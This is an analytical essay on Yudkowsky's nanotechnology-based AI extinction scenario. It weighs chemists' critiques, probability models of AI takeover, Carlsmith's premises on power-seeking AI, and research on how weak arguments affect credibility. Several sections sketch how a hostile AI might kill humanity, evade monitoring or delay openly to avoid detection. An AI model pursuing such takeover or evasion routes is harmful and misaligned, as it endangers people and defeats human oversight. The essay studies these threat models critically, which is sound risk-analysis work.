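The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area, to kill everyone. In this version, the 2008 plan ends with "diamondoid bacteria", solar-powered machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everybody at the same moment. titotal traced the phrase to a tweet of September 2021 and found no use of it in the scientific literature. A commenter under titotal's essay pointed out that the idea was older than the phrase, since Yudkowsky had been telling much the same story for at least ten years.

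Nanotechnology has a second use in *AGI Ruin*, and critics have paid less attention to it. Yudkowsky uses it to indicate how capable an AI must be before a mistake becomes fatal. He argues that the first group to control a powerful AI would need it to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he does not advocate, is an AI whose nanomachines destroy the world's specialized computer chips. He also offers "build nanotechnology" as a task that no AI could learn by failing a million times in training, because each failure would be too expensive. If MNT were impossible, he would need other examples of both an attack and a rescue, and he believes that no weaker rescue exists. His point about training would hold for any expensive and unprecedented task.

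### The critics of 2023

The computational physicist titotal examined the scenario in September 2023 and asked Moriarty for his opinion. Moriarty answered that it was a very long way off. He said that nobody had used scanning probes to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure in the thirty-three years since IBM's xenon letters, and that routinely picking up and dropping an atom was much harder than pushing one around. The Ottawa group's four-carbon chain has since weakened his point about picking up and dropping atoms more than his point about three-dimensional structures.

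According to titotal, Freitas and Merkle's own calculations showed that two of the proposed carbon-placing tools would fuse if their working ends met, and that a tool could ruin itself by tearing hydrogen off its neighbour. A factory running millions of these tools side by side would have to keep them apart at all times. Titotal guessed that Drexler-style factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all, and compared them unfavourably with fusion power, which has a proof of concept.

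The main disagreement is over how much an AI would speed up research. Titotal expected a modest change, because accurate quantum simulations of molecules can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments failed. An AI that relied on human laboratories would move at a human pace. To work without them, it would first need humans to build a highly automated laboratory.

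Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that this missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could manage it in a few years. He thought people could do the physical work for them without determining how fast it went. He put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80 per cent. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that some extremely powerful nanofactory would appear, and a 5 per cent chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. Titotal gave the diamond-like factory between 0 and 10 per cent, but was more than 95 per cent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria could exist. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 per cent figure, and thought titotal had done the same.

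The two men agreed that nature has not exhausted the possibilities, but they disagreed about diamond and about time. Another commenter noted that giving up diamond has a drawback, because a softer machine has to rely on random motion, tolerate failed steps and carry repair equipment, and it ends up looking much like a cell.

A blogger who knew biochemistry in detail made this the centre of a broader attack in the same year. He argued that useful chemistry at ordinary temperatures needs catalysts that change shape, and that a machine full of flexible catalysts gains little from a rigid arm. He also argued that a dry interior would make the parts stick together, and that a vacuum would leak whenever the machine took in material. The chemicals needed to lay down diamond would destroy any enzyme, and nothing could remove carbon from a finished diamond shell to let the machine inside divide. Readers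 objected that he had ruled out design choices one at a time, when an engineer would change several together, and that he had made more than a dozen points that each needed an expert to judge. Both complaints are fair, but his question about how a machine in a diamond shell could divide is a good one for anyone who calls such machines "bacteria".

Even sympathetic specialists now tie the technology to AI. Snodin gave advanced nanotechnology a 4 or 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* he put the chance over the next couple of decades at only 1 or 2 per cent if no transformative AI appears first. The periods differ slightly, but if one treats them as the same and supposes that transformative AI has an even chance of arriving, the figures imply a chance of about 7.5 per cent in the worlds where it does:

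0.045 = (0.5 × 0.015) + (0.5 × 0.075)

If these guesses are right, most of the danger from nanotechnology depends on AI, but it doesn't follow that the danger from AI depends on nanotechnology.

### What holds a protein together

Yudkowsky replied to the September essay that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" because it made people worry that there was no known way to build diamond. He now preferred the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria. The new phrase started a second argument, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, the strong kind in which atoms share electrons.

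For more than 15 years he had told audiences that weak van der Waals forces hold proteins together, whereas stronger machines would use covalent bonds. He compared these forces to static cling to explain why flesh is softer than diamond, and therefore why something tougher than what evolution had produced could be built.

The physicist objected that a protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. Hydrogen bonds hold much of the chain's folded shape in place, with help from several other forces and sometimes from further covalent bonds between sulphur atoms. A typical covalent bond takes a few hundred kilojoules per mole to break, a hydrogen bond around 10, and a van der Waals contact between about 0.4 and 4. Anyone who has studied chemistry will therefore notice that a speaker who says biology uses static cling "instead of" covalent bonds has left out the bonds that form the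 backbone of every protein.

Yudkowsky answered that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, like steel beams joined with sticky tape. He withdrew one of his statements because wood owes its strength to a covalent network, and he conceded that bone is weaker than diamond mainly because of irregularities and fault lines. He defended the rest as a first explanation for people who had no idea that stronger molecular machinery might be possible.

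An organic chemist then checked the physicist's essay and broadly agreed with it, but corrected both sides. Yudkowsky was right that some proteins keep their shape mostly without covalent bonds, but he had named the wrong forces. In water, the main ones are hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily groups to avoid water. The physicist had estimated that about 90 per cent of the bonds in one common structure were covalent, but the chemist thought such counts meant little because many weak bonds together can be harder to break than one strong bond. Breaking 40 hydrogen bonds at once, at 10 kilojoules per mole each, takes 400 kilojoules per mole, more than the roughly 350 needed to break a single bond between two carbon atoms. A long fibre can therefore snap before it slides out of its bundle. The body's load-bearing proteins, such as collagen and keratin, also have covalent strands along their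 whole length, so the weak bonds are not where Yudkowsky placed them.

A protein engineer who joined the discussion called the static-cling line obviously wrong factually but a pretty good analogy, because it conveys how delicate a protein's working shape is. That seems about right. The mistake could make a chemist stop reading, but it doesn't affect whether stronger machines are possible, since Drexler's argument for them never relied on van der Waals forces.

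### What the 2025 book says

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expected readers to doubt that the technology was possible. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the supplement's index for the relevant chapter, lists "Aren't you imagining impossible sci-fi technology?" among the questions that the book itself answers.

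Their long online treatment of the subject, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, says that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", and that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even in a world without such a quick way to win. They deliberately wrote the book's takeover story without assuming that the AI can manufacture things with atomic precision. Molecular machines appear only at the end of the story, after the AI has won and is pushing its technology towards the limits of physics. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* describes the specific inventions in that ending as speculative best guesses.

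The authors have not given up the idea, though. In the same supplement they say that a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". They treat *Nanosystems* as having shown what mechanosynthesis would allow, which goes further than the National Research Council did. They repeat the static-cling explanation and still name van der Waals forces, but they now acknowledge the covalent backbone and the sulphur bonds in a footnote.

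*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also draws on Freitas's paper about replicators that eat the biosphere. It cites his calculation that airborne machines could black out the sky in under three days, and offers a guess that the physical limit for consuming the biosphere is between three hours and thirty days. According to a footnote, Freitas's paper mixes cautious and incautious assumptions, so it gives neither a maximum nor a minimum. An AI trying to evade the kind of monitoring Freitas recommended would also have to go more slowly than physics allows.

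Their case for speed rests on a judgement that inventing such machines is mostly a matter of thinking. They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and they do not expect the testing to take long. A simple sum shows how much depends on the second expectation. If a project needs C years of human thought and L years of laboratory work, and thought speeds up by a factor s, the total time is:

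T = L + C/s

Suppose, using invented numbers, that human scientists would need 30 years of thinking followed by 10 years of experiments to build a nanofactory. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about 26 hours, but the project would still take ten years. Thinking even faster would save almost no time. To finish within a year, the AI would have to cut the time spent on experiments tenfold, by choosing better experiments or running many at once.

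Perhaps an AI could manage with fewer experiments, since human scientists waste a great many. But the computer studies had given no sign of the practical problems that ended Moriarty's work on diamond. The supplement's main evidence for quick progress is that cells already contain tiny factories, some of which double in less than a day. This evidence supports the case for machines that resemble cells but, as with Drexler's argument in 1981, doesn't extend to stiff, dry ones.

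### "It would find another way"

Yudkowsky has called the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much. That claim is false if chemistry rules the machines out, so Titotal and the other critics were answering something Yudkowsky had said. His defenders often call the scenario an illustration instead. An illustration doesn't depend on the machines being possible, so the chemical objections don't refute it, but for the same reason it doesn't support the conclusion.

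Both rest on the more general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win. The supplement argues, as Freitas and Merkle did about assemblers, that only one design has to work, so no failed example can refute the claim. Yudkowsky often uses a chess comparison, in which a beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without being able to predict the champion's moves. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a section on this contrast between easy and hard calls. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because people trust the champion on the basis of thousands of recorded games played under fixed rules. Nobody has a record of contests between superintelligences and civilizations, and a superintelligence might still lose if the laws of chemistry or the time needed for experiments ruled out its strongest options.

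The general claim can still be tested before any superintelligence exists. If it is right, more capable systems should solve physical problems with far fewer experiments than people need. If AI systems kept getting more capable while laboratory work stayed as slow as ever, the claim would lose support. One such test has already partly supported Yudkowsky. Critics of his early scenario doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and *AGI Ruin* notes that fewer people said so after AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 did not solve the problem from physics alone, since it got much of its accuracy by comparing related natural proteins, but it is also far from a superintelligence.

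How much the loss of one example should matter depends on the form of the argument. Suppose that a hostile AI has three possible routes to catastrophe, with chances of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and that the third is nanotechnology. The numbers are invented, and they assume that each route succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496

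or about 50 per cent. If a chemist now proves that the nanotechnology route is impossible, the last factor becomes 1:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44

The total drops by less than six points. In an argument where the AI must have nanotechnology, however, every step has to succeed, so the total is the product of the steps' chances, and a single step with a chance of zero makes the total zero.

Philosophers call an argument with alternative routes disjunctive, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's published debate on AI, which began in 2008, has a chapter on disjunctions. The usual mistake is to treat the routes as independent when they share a requirement. Suppose all three routes require the AI to develop something new in the physical world before anyone notices. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, and the chance that at least one route then succeeds is 62 per cent, the total is again about 50 per cent (0.8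 × 0.62 = 0.496). If a reader concludes from the history of mechanosynthesis that physical research is slower and easier to detect than he thought, and lowers the 80 per cent to 60, the total falls to about 37 per cent.

| What the critic establishes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One of three independent routes is closed | 50% | 44% |
| A requirement that all the routes share is less likely | 50% | 37% |
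| A step that the argument cannot do without is impossible | any figure | 0% |

A chemist's proof about diamond belongs in the first row, and Titotal's point about the pace of experiments belongs in the second. Titotal's point is more serious for that reason, although it does not prove that anything is impossible.

### Accounts that do without it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay that AI could defeat humanity even if it were no smarter than people. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If those copies shared an aim opposed to ours, they would be dangerous through ordinary means such as money, hacking and human allies.

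Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the case as six premises in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. His estimates were for the period up to 2070, each one assuming that the earlier premises hold:

| Premise | Chance |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
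| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity loses control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10. His argument has the fragile form because all six premises must hold. Nanotechnology is not one of them and could enter only as one of many ways the fifth might come true. If a reader ruled it out and lowered the fifth premise's probability from 40 to 35 per cent, the total would fall from 5.1 to 4.5 per cent.

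Attempts by people close to Yudkowsky to state his case more formally show the same shift. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version with explicit premises, and *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* supplied one, though it insists that the real reasons are many separate pieces of evidence. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* reduces the case to ten points and begins with an AI that is very good at science and engineering in general.

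Official assessments leave nanomachines out of their main categories. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the dangers into malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and wider effects on society. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about the strain that very rapid progress would put on institutions. The challenges it covers, such as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space, would arise even if no AI attacked anyone.

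The clearest example of a writer replacing nanotechnology with another threat is a 2026 essay on AI risk by the economics blogger Noah Smith, which uses an engineered virus instead. This removes the weakest step in the argument, because viruses already exist and copy themselves, and no chemist will say that they violate the rules of chemistry. Open questions remain about whether an AI could design a virus that killed nearly everybody, and whether it could get anyone to make it.

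In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanomachines killed people and also gave the AI its own factories and power stations. A virus could kill people, but it could not build or repair equipment. An AI that killed its human helpers before it had enough robots to replace them would soon lose its electricity. A cautious AI would therefore have to wait, trade and build openly, possibly for years, which would give people longer to notice and respond. Accounts without nanotechnology are easier to believe, but they make the sudden, simultaneous death of everyone harder to explain, and most of them describe a slower loss of control.

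### Who makes the case now

Ten years ago, the people who warned about AI looked rather like those who had warned about nanotechnology, and some had warned about both. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, said he had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy body of ideas from the margins of academic thought. The NZ Herald wrote that most full-time AI researchers considered fears about AI premature. Daniela Rus, who directed MIT's large AI laboratory, told the paper that the subject rarely came up.

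That changed in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In May he, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Only about one in seven of those invited replied, but nobody has ever put a similar question about MNT to a comparable number of chemists.

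Drexler's side never had anyone like Hinton, who came to fear the technology he had helped develop. The nearest equivalent would have been Smalley changing his mind and saying publicly that the fullerenes he had helped discover frightened him.

Critics reply that none of this is evidence. Philip Ball, who had told British sixth-formers about grey goo in 2003, argued in October 2026 that the insiders' standing proves nothing by itself. He has a point, and one can take it further. Hinton is an authority on neural networks but has no special knowledge of virology, chemistry or war, so he is about as well placed to judge how a clever program could wipe out a population as Rees was to judge replicators. LeCun, who won the same prize for the same work, thinks the fears are badly mistaken. Company heads who say their product might end the world are also saying that it is very powerful, which can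 help sell it.

But the insiders' testimony is some evidence on the questions they do know about, such as how quickly the systems are improving and how well anyone understands their inner workings. Those questions bear directly on Carlsmith's first and third premises, though the testimony adds little evidence about the fifth.

The change is also evidence about why specialists accept or reject an outsider's warning. Yudkowsky had been making his argument, nanobots included, since before 2008, and most AI researchers took no notice. The technology then advanced, while his manner and lack of a degree stayed the same. Hinton said he had thought systems cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, until recent progress persuaded him otherwise. In this field, at least, an outsider's reputation and his use of nanotechnology in his argument did not stop specialists from changing their minds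 once they saw new evidence in their own work. They may have done so later than they would have otherwise, and there is no way to count those who never did.

### Nanotechnology as a reason to dismiss AI risk

Clear cases of someone rejecting AI risk as a whole because of the nanotechnology scenario are harder to find than the scenario's notoriety suggests. The best example comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of the movements around AI safety. According to titotal, Torres cited the term "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the risk and called it "patently ridiculous".

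Other hostile accounts mention nanomachines but base little of their criticism on them. RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists his belief that AIs will gain almost unlimited control over the physical world through nanotechnology as one of many things it finds absurd. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduced him as a smart person with preposterous beliefs, and compared him with a geneticist who believes in the resurrection. That introduction was about Yudkowsky's views on intelligent machines in general. A reader with this attitude would hardly have been persuaded by a scenario that used a virus instead of nanotechnology.

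Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, has described having the same reaction. He lists diamondoid bacteria and the paper-clips of another famous thought experiment among the images that made the subject feel unreal to him. He did not treat that feeling as an argument, and he went on to write his report.

Titotal worried that readers who searched for "diamondoid bacteria" and found only Yudkowsky and people quoting him would conclude that he had made it up. The later essay on proteins added that such mistakes filter out people who know some chemistry, leaving the credulous. Both are plausible guesses, but neither essay measured how readers react.

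In a comment on titotal's essay, Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, wrote that she would be surprised if nanotechnology were the only AI threat that looked alarming in theory but failed on the engineering, and she asked for similar investigations of the others. Kokotajlo thought she had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that an amateur's first guess at how to build something is very weak evidence of what a million superintelligences could build. Nobody in the nineteenth century, he noted, could have explained how to make most twentieth-century inventions. His objection does not undermine Wen's request, because she was asking people to check the other threats and had not assumed that they would fail. The biochemically minded blogger considered worrying about grey goo a waste of time, but he did not dismiss other AI threats, and said in the same essay that a superintelligent AI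 might well have other ways to take over societies or kill most of humanity.

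## Experiments on weak arguments, outspoken advocates and trust

Some people who write about AI suspect that the nanotechnology scenario puts readers off the rest of the case. This would be credibility spillover, a change in trust in one claim caused by the reputation of another claim or of the people who make both. Experimenters can look for spillover by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a message. The most relevant experiments were about smoking, hotels, climate policy, protests and AI, but none tested a claim about molecular nanotechnology, so applying their results to Drexler's argument takes some guesswork.

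### Weak reasons beside strong ones

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information makes people respond less strongly to relevant information. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) illustrates it with a student who studies 30 hours a week. Someone who also learns the student's favourite colour may expect lower grades than someone told only about the studying.

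A doubtful route to catastrophe is a weak but relevant argument, so a later finding applies to it better. *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) reported seven experiments, most of which compared people who chose what to put in an offer with people who judged it. The choosers usually added a small extra, such as a free song with a music player, because they expected it to make the offer look more valuable. But people who saw the offer with the extra valued it less than others valued the offer without it.

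The 2014 paper tested whether the same thing happens with arguments. It compared each of several "top 10" lists of reasons, taken from public agencies and websites, with a shortened version that kept only the strongest reasons. The table gives the judges' ratings from both papers, on a scale of 1 to 7. The last column divides the gap between the two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers were.

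| What people judged | Judges | Strong part alone | With weaker additions | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music player, plus a free song | 42 | $242 | $177 | 0.67 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool, plus a three-star restaurant | 151 | $109 a night | $92 a night | 0.34 |
| $750 fine for littering, plus two hours of community service | 112 | 5.83 for severity | 5.22 | 0.44 |
| $1,750 scholarship, plus $15 for books | 63 | 4.29 for generosity | 3.34 | 0.68 |
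| Two reasons to quit smoking, or ten | 34 | 5.36 for inclination to quit | 3.90 | 0.81 |
| Three reasons to vote, or ten | 107 | 6.25 for likelihood of voting | 5.54 | 0.39 |
| One reason to attend a university, or ten | 223 | 4.48 for being convinced | 4.01 | 0.29 |

The smallest samples produced the largest gaps. With fewer than 70 judges the gap was about 0.7 or 0.8 standard deviations, and with more than 100 it was 0.3 or 0.4. This pattern may be a coincidence, but it would also appear if journals published small studies only when the results were striking. Many of the gaps are also only just statistically significant, so the lower figures are probably more accurate. Weaver and Garcia worked on both the 2012 and 2014 papers, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

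Weaver and colleagues explain the effect by how people combine information. Someone putting an offer together looks at each item separately and includes whatever is better than nothing. Someone judging the offer forms a single impression of the whole, which behaves more like an average than a sum. Suppose *n* arguments have an average strength of *m*, and a writer adds one of strength *x*:

new average = m + (x − m)/(n + 1)

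The average falls whenever *x* is less than *m*, even if the new argument is a reasonable one.

A reader who judges a case by its average plausibility can find it weaker after an addition that makes its conclusion more likely. In the earlier invented example of a hostile AI, adding nanotechnology as a third route to catastrophe raises the chance that at least one route succeeds from 44 to about 50 per cent, but lowers the average chance per route from 25 to 20 per cent.

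Consumer researchers who followed up the 2012 paper found that people like a bundle more when they can compare it with the smaller offer than when they see it alone. This may be why the choosers guessed wrong, since they had seen both offers and the judges had seen only one. Likewise, a writer who has considered the case for AI risk with and without nanomachines may find the fuller version stronger, while most readers will see only one version.

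The averaging effect may also depend on how closely people read. In the 2014 paper, Weaver and colleagues gave reasons to exercise to 54 students who wanted to be fit. Those who enjoy careful thinking were more inclined to exercise after reading three reasons (4.99 out of 7) than after ten (3.66). The others were slightly more inclined after ten, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

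A plainly wrong argument can do a different kind of damage, because a listener may conclude that the speaker is unreliable and doubt the good arguments too. Petty and Cacioppo found in 1984 that the effect of weak arguments depends on whether the issue will affect the audience. They gave students either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university. When the exam was due the following year, the strong arguments were more persuasive. When it was ten years away, the students were more impressed by the number of arguments, and the nine specious ones persuaded them more.

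If that result carries over, the same mistake could affect two audiences in opposite ways. A chemist who reads that something like static cling holds proteins together knows enough to spot the error and may stop trusting the author, while a casual reader who hears about a distant catastrophe may just see one more reason to worry.

### Scientists who take sides

Chemists disliked the publicity around Drexler's ideas as well as the ideas themselves. According to *Controversy matters*, a study of advocacy by scientists, strong feelings about whether scientists should campaign rest more on assumption and anecdote than on evidence. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tried to provide evidence in a 2017 paper. In the summer of 2014 they showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook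 post in which he promoted a recent interview. The versions ranged from a report of new findings to a call for a specific policy.

A co-author described the results in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Wilson's credibility did not fall when he urged action on climate change, or even when he called for cutting carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that fall as slight, and reports the researchers' view that the issue a scientist campaigns on may matter more than the campaigning itself.

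A single Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy. Wilson said nothing openly partisan, and he was an older white man, which is what many people expect a scientist to look like. Conservatives found him less credible whether or not he took a position.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 people in the United States descriptions of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. They predicted that reading these descriptions would reduce support for oil and gas drilling, but it did not. So a scientist who joins a protest may persuade fewer people than the protesters hope.

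Both experiments were on the general public, whereas Drexler's main difficulty was with chemists. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the concern that campaigning might reduce the public's trust in science from the concern that it might make colleagues doubt a scientist's ability to produce objective knowledge. We can infer little about the second from an experiment on the first. Wilson also had advantages that Drexler lacked, including a recognized position in the field and a basic finding that most of his colleagues accepted. The nuclear result is closest to Drexler's case, since it suggests that advocates lose some trust when they propose something unpopular.

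### Extreme groups beside moderate ones

Sociologists call the most extreme group in a movement its radical flank. Such a group might make the whole movement look unreasonable or make the moderates look sensible by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested these possibilities in two online experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They varied one group's aims and tactics separately, then asked all participants about a second, peaceful group whose description never changed.

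In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about animal rights groups, and the radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat lorries with blood and entrails. In the second, 1,656 people read about climate groups, and the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Average support for the peaceful group was higher when the other group used such tactics. It was 5.25 rather than 5.01 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and 73.2 rather than 69.3 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both differences are only about 0.14 standard deviations.

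Being radical greatly reduced a group's own support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group was 2.99 when its tactics were radical and 3.94 when they were moderate. Radical aims reduced its support even more.

But radical aims made no clear difference to support for the peaceful group. Participants who had read about a group that wanted to end all use of animal products, or all use of fossil fuels within a year, supported the peaceful group about as much as those who had read about milder aims.

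Other studies have found similar or mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues used invented newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable catering (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking (455 participants). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment and lowered support for the radicals in the American one. In a separate study, researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The survey had no randomly assigned comparison group, so it is weaker evidence about cause than the experiments.

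Extreme tactics can still hurt a movement. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff in which harmful or highly disruptive protests made people identify less with the movements behind them. This is compatible with the flank effect, because a violent group can lose support while making a peaceful group look better.

The flank experiments are evidence against a general rule that fringe advocates harm a cause, but they are not evidence that the nanotechnology advocates helped theirs. Drexler's supporters made radical claims but used ordinary tactics such as books, conferences and blogs, and in these experiments radical aims alone neither helped nor harmed moderate groups. The experiments also measured support for groups, and a person can come to support a moderate group more without finding its factual claims more convincing.

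The effect also requires an audience that can tell the two groups apart. Simpson and colleagues gave the groups different names and described them within minutes of each other, which they admit may have favoured a contrast. They suggest that opponents could weaken or even reverse the effect by persuading the public that the groups are the same. In the AI debate, someone who knows the subject might contrast Yudkowsky with Carlsmith, whose argument does not need nanomachines. But Yudkowsky also makes the general case himself, and the experiments on mixed arguments are a better guide to how readers respond when they get both claims from him.

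### Frightening headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They registered their predictions in advance. Each group read five headlines with short introductions on a single subject, which was either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

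The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that drop narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

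This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not immediately displace other worries, but it can't rule out an effect from years of coverage. Nobody told the participants that the catastrophe headlines were wrong, so the experiments did not test whether a discredited claim damages the credibility of a sound one. A closer test would give three groups of readers the same case for AI risk, with nanomachines as the example, an engineered virus as the example, or no example. Some of the readers given an example would also see a specialist's criticism of it, and everyone would then rate the case overall.

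The experiments are relevant to a common objection to talk of AI catastrophe, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to this argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turning companies' and politicians' attention to the future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues find no evidence that such talk increases investment. They argue that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm.

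A survey of the public can't establish what executives and politicians do. But even if every premise of the Distraction Argument were true, its conclusion would only be about the effects of discussing the danger, and the danger could still be real.

Some critics also question the people giving the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues cite Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, who doubts the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. But *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that, at least in long interviews, most of the disagreement is about forecasts and what causes what. The researchers used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that 82 per cent contradicted each other.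 For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled, agree that extinction would be unacceptable and on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

The method is weakened by its reliance on unstated premises. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one that the speaker left out and the models had to supply. Koçak and colleagues also have no separate category for attacks on a speaker's character or record, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Guests with hours to explain themselves may rely on these attacks less than newspaper columnists do.

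### When a source's record is evidence

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risks in public, quotes a *Washington Post* article that described AI's existential risk as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Even if that history is accurate, it does not show that the thought experiments are wrong.

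Readers who can check a claim themselves do not need to trust its source. Anybody can confirm that one machine becomes about 69 billion after 36 doublings, but few people can check the friction estimates in *Nanosystems*. Most have to take somebody's word for them, so that person's record becomes evidence of whether the estimates are right.

Bayes' rule shows how much a warning should count. Let *p* be the probability of a danger before anyone speaks, *a* the chance that a particular person would warn of it if it were real, and *b* the chance that he would warn of it if it were not. After the warning, the probability is:

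pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the danger starts at 5 per cent. The first person to speak is an alarmist, who warns 90 per cent of the time if a danger is real and 60 per cent of the time if it is not:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

The warning raises the probability only to about 7 per cent. A more careful person warns 50 per cent of the time if a danger is real and 5 per cent of the time if it is not:

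(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.34

Her warning raises it to about 34 per cent. She misses half of all real dangers, far more than the alarmist does, but her warning is stronger evidence because she so rarely gives a false one. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 10 for her and 1.5 for him.

An unreliable warning is not evidence of safety. If someone warns equally often whether or not a danger is real, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5 per cent. It would fall only if that person were more likely to warn of a false danger than a real one. So a reader who becomes more confident that grey goo will never happen because a notorious alarmist predicted it has probably made a mistake.

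Learning that a source has a poor record can still justify a large drop in belief if the belief depended on trusting that source. Suppose a reader thinks the alarmist is careful and raises his estimate to 34 per cent. When he discovers his mistake, he should lower it to about 7 per cent because his evidence was weaker than he thought, even though he has learned nothing new about the danger itself.

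Whether an error about one subject should reduce trust in claims about another depends on the cause of the error. If Yudkowsky's early date for nanotechnology was wrong because he generally expects technologies to arrive sooner than they do, readers should also discount his dates for AI. A mistake about the forces inside proteins is less relevant to whether people can control an AI system. Neither error affects arguments that Carlsmith or Karnofsky make without relying on Yudkowsky's word.

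A warning may deserve more weight when the speaker loses something by giving it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* lists among the arguments for activism that it signals how urgent a problem is. In the formula, the prospect of a large loss lowers *b* by discouraging people who don't believe what they are saying. It doesn't stop people who are sincere but wrong, and the advocates of molecular nanotechnology often seem to have been sincere.

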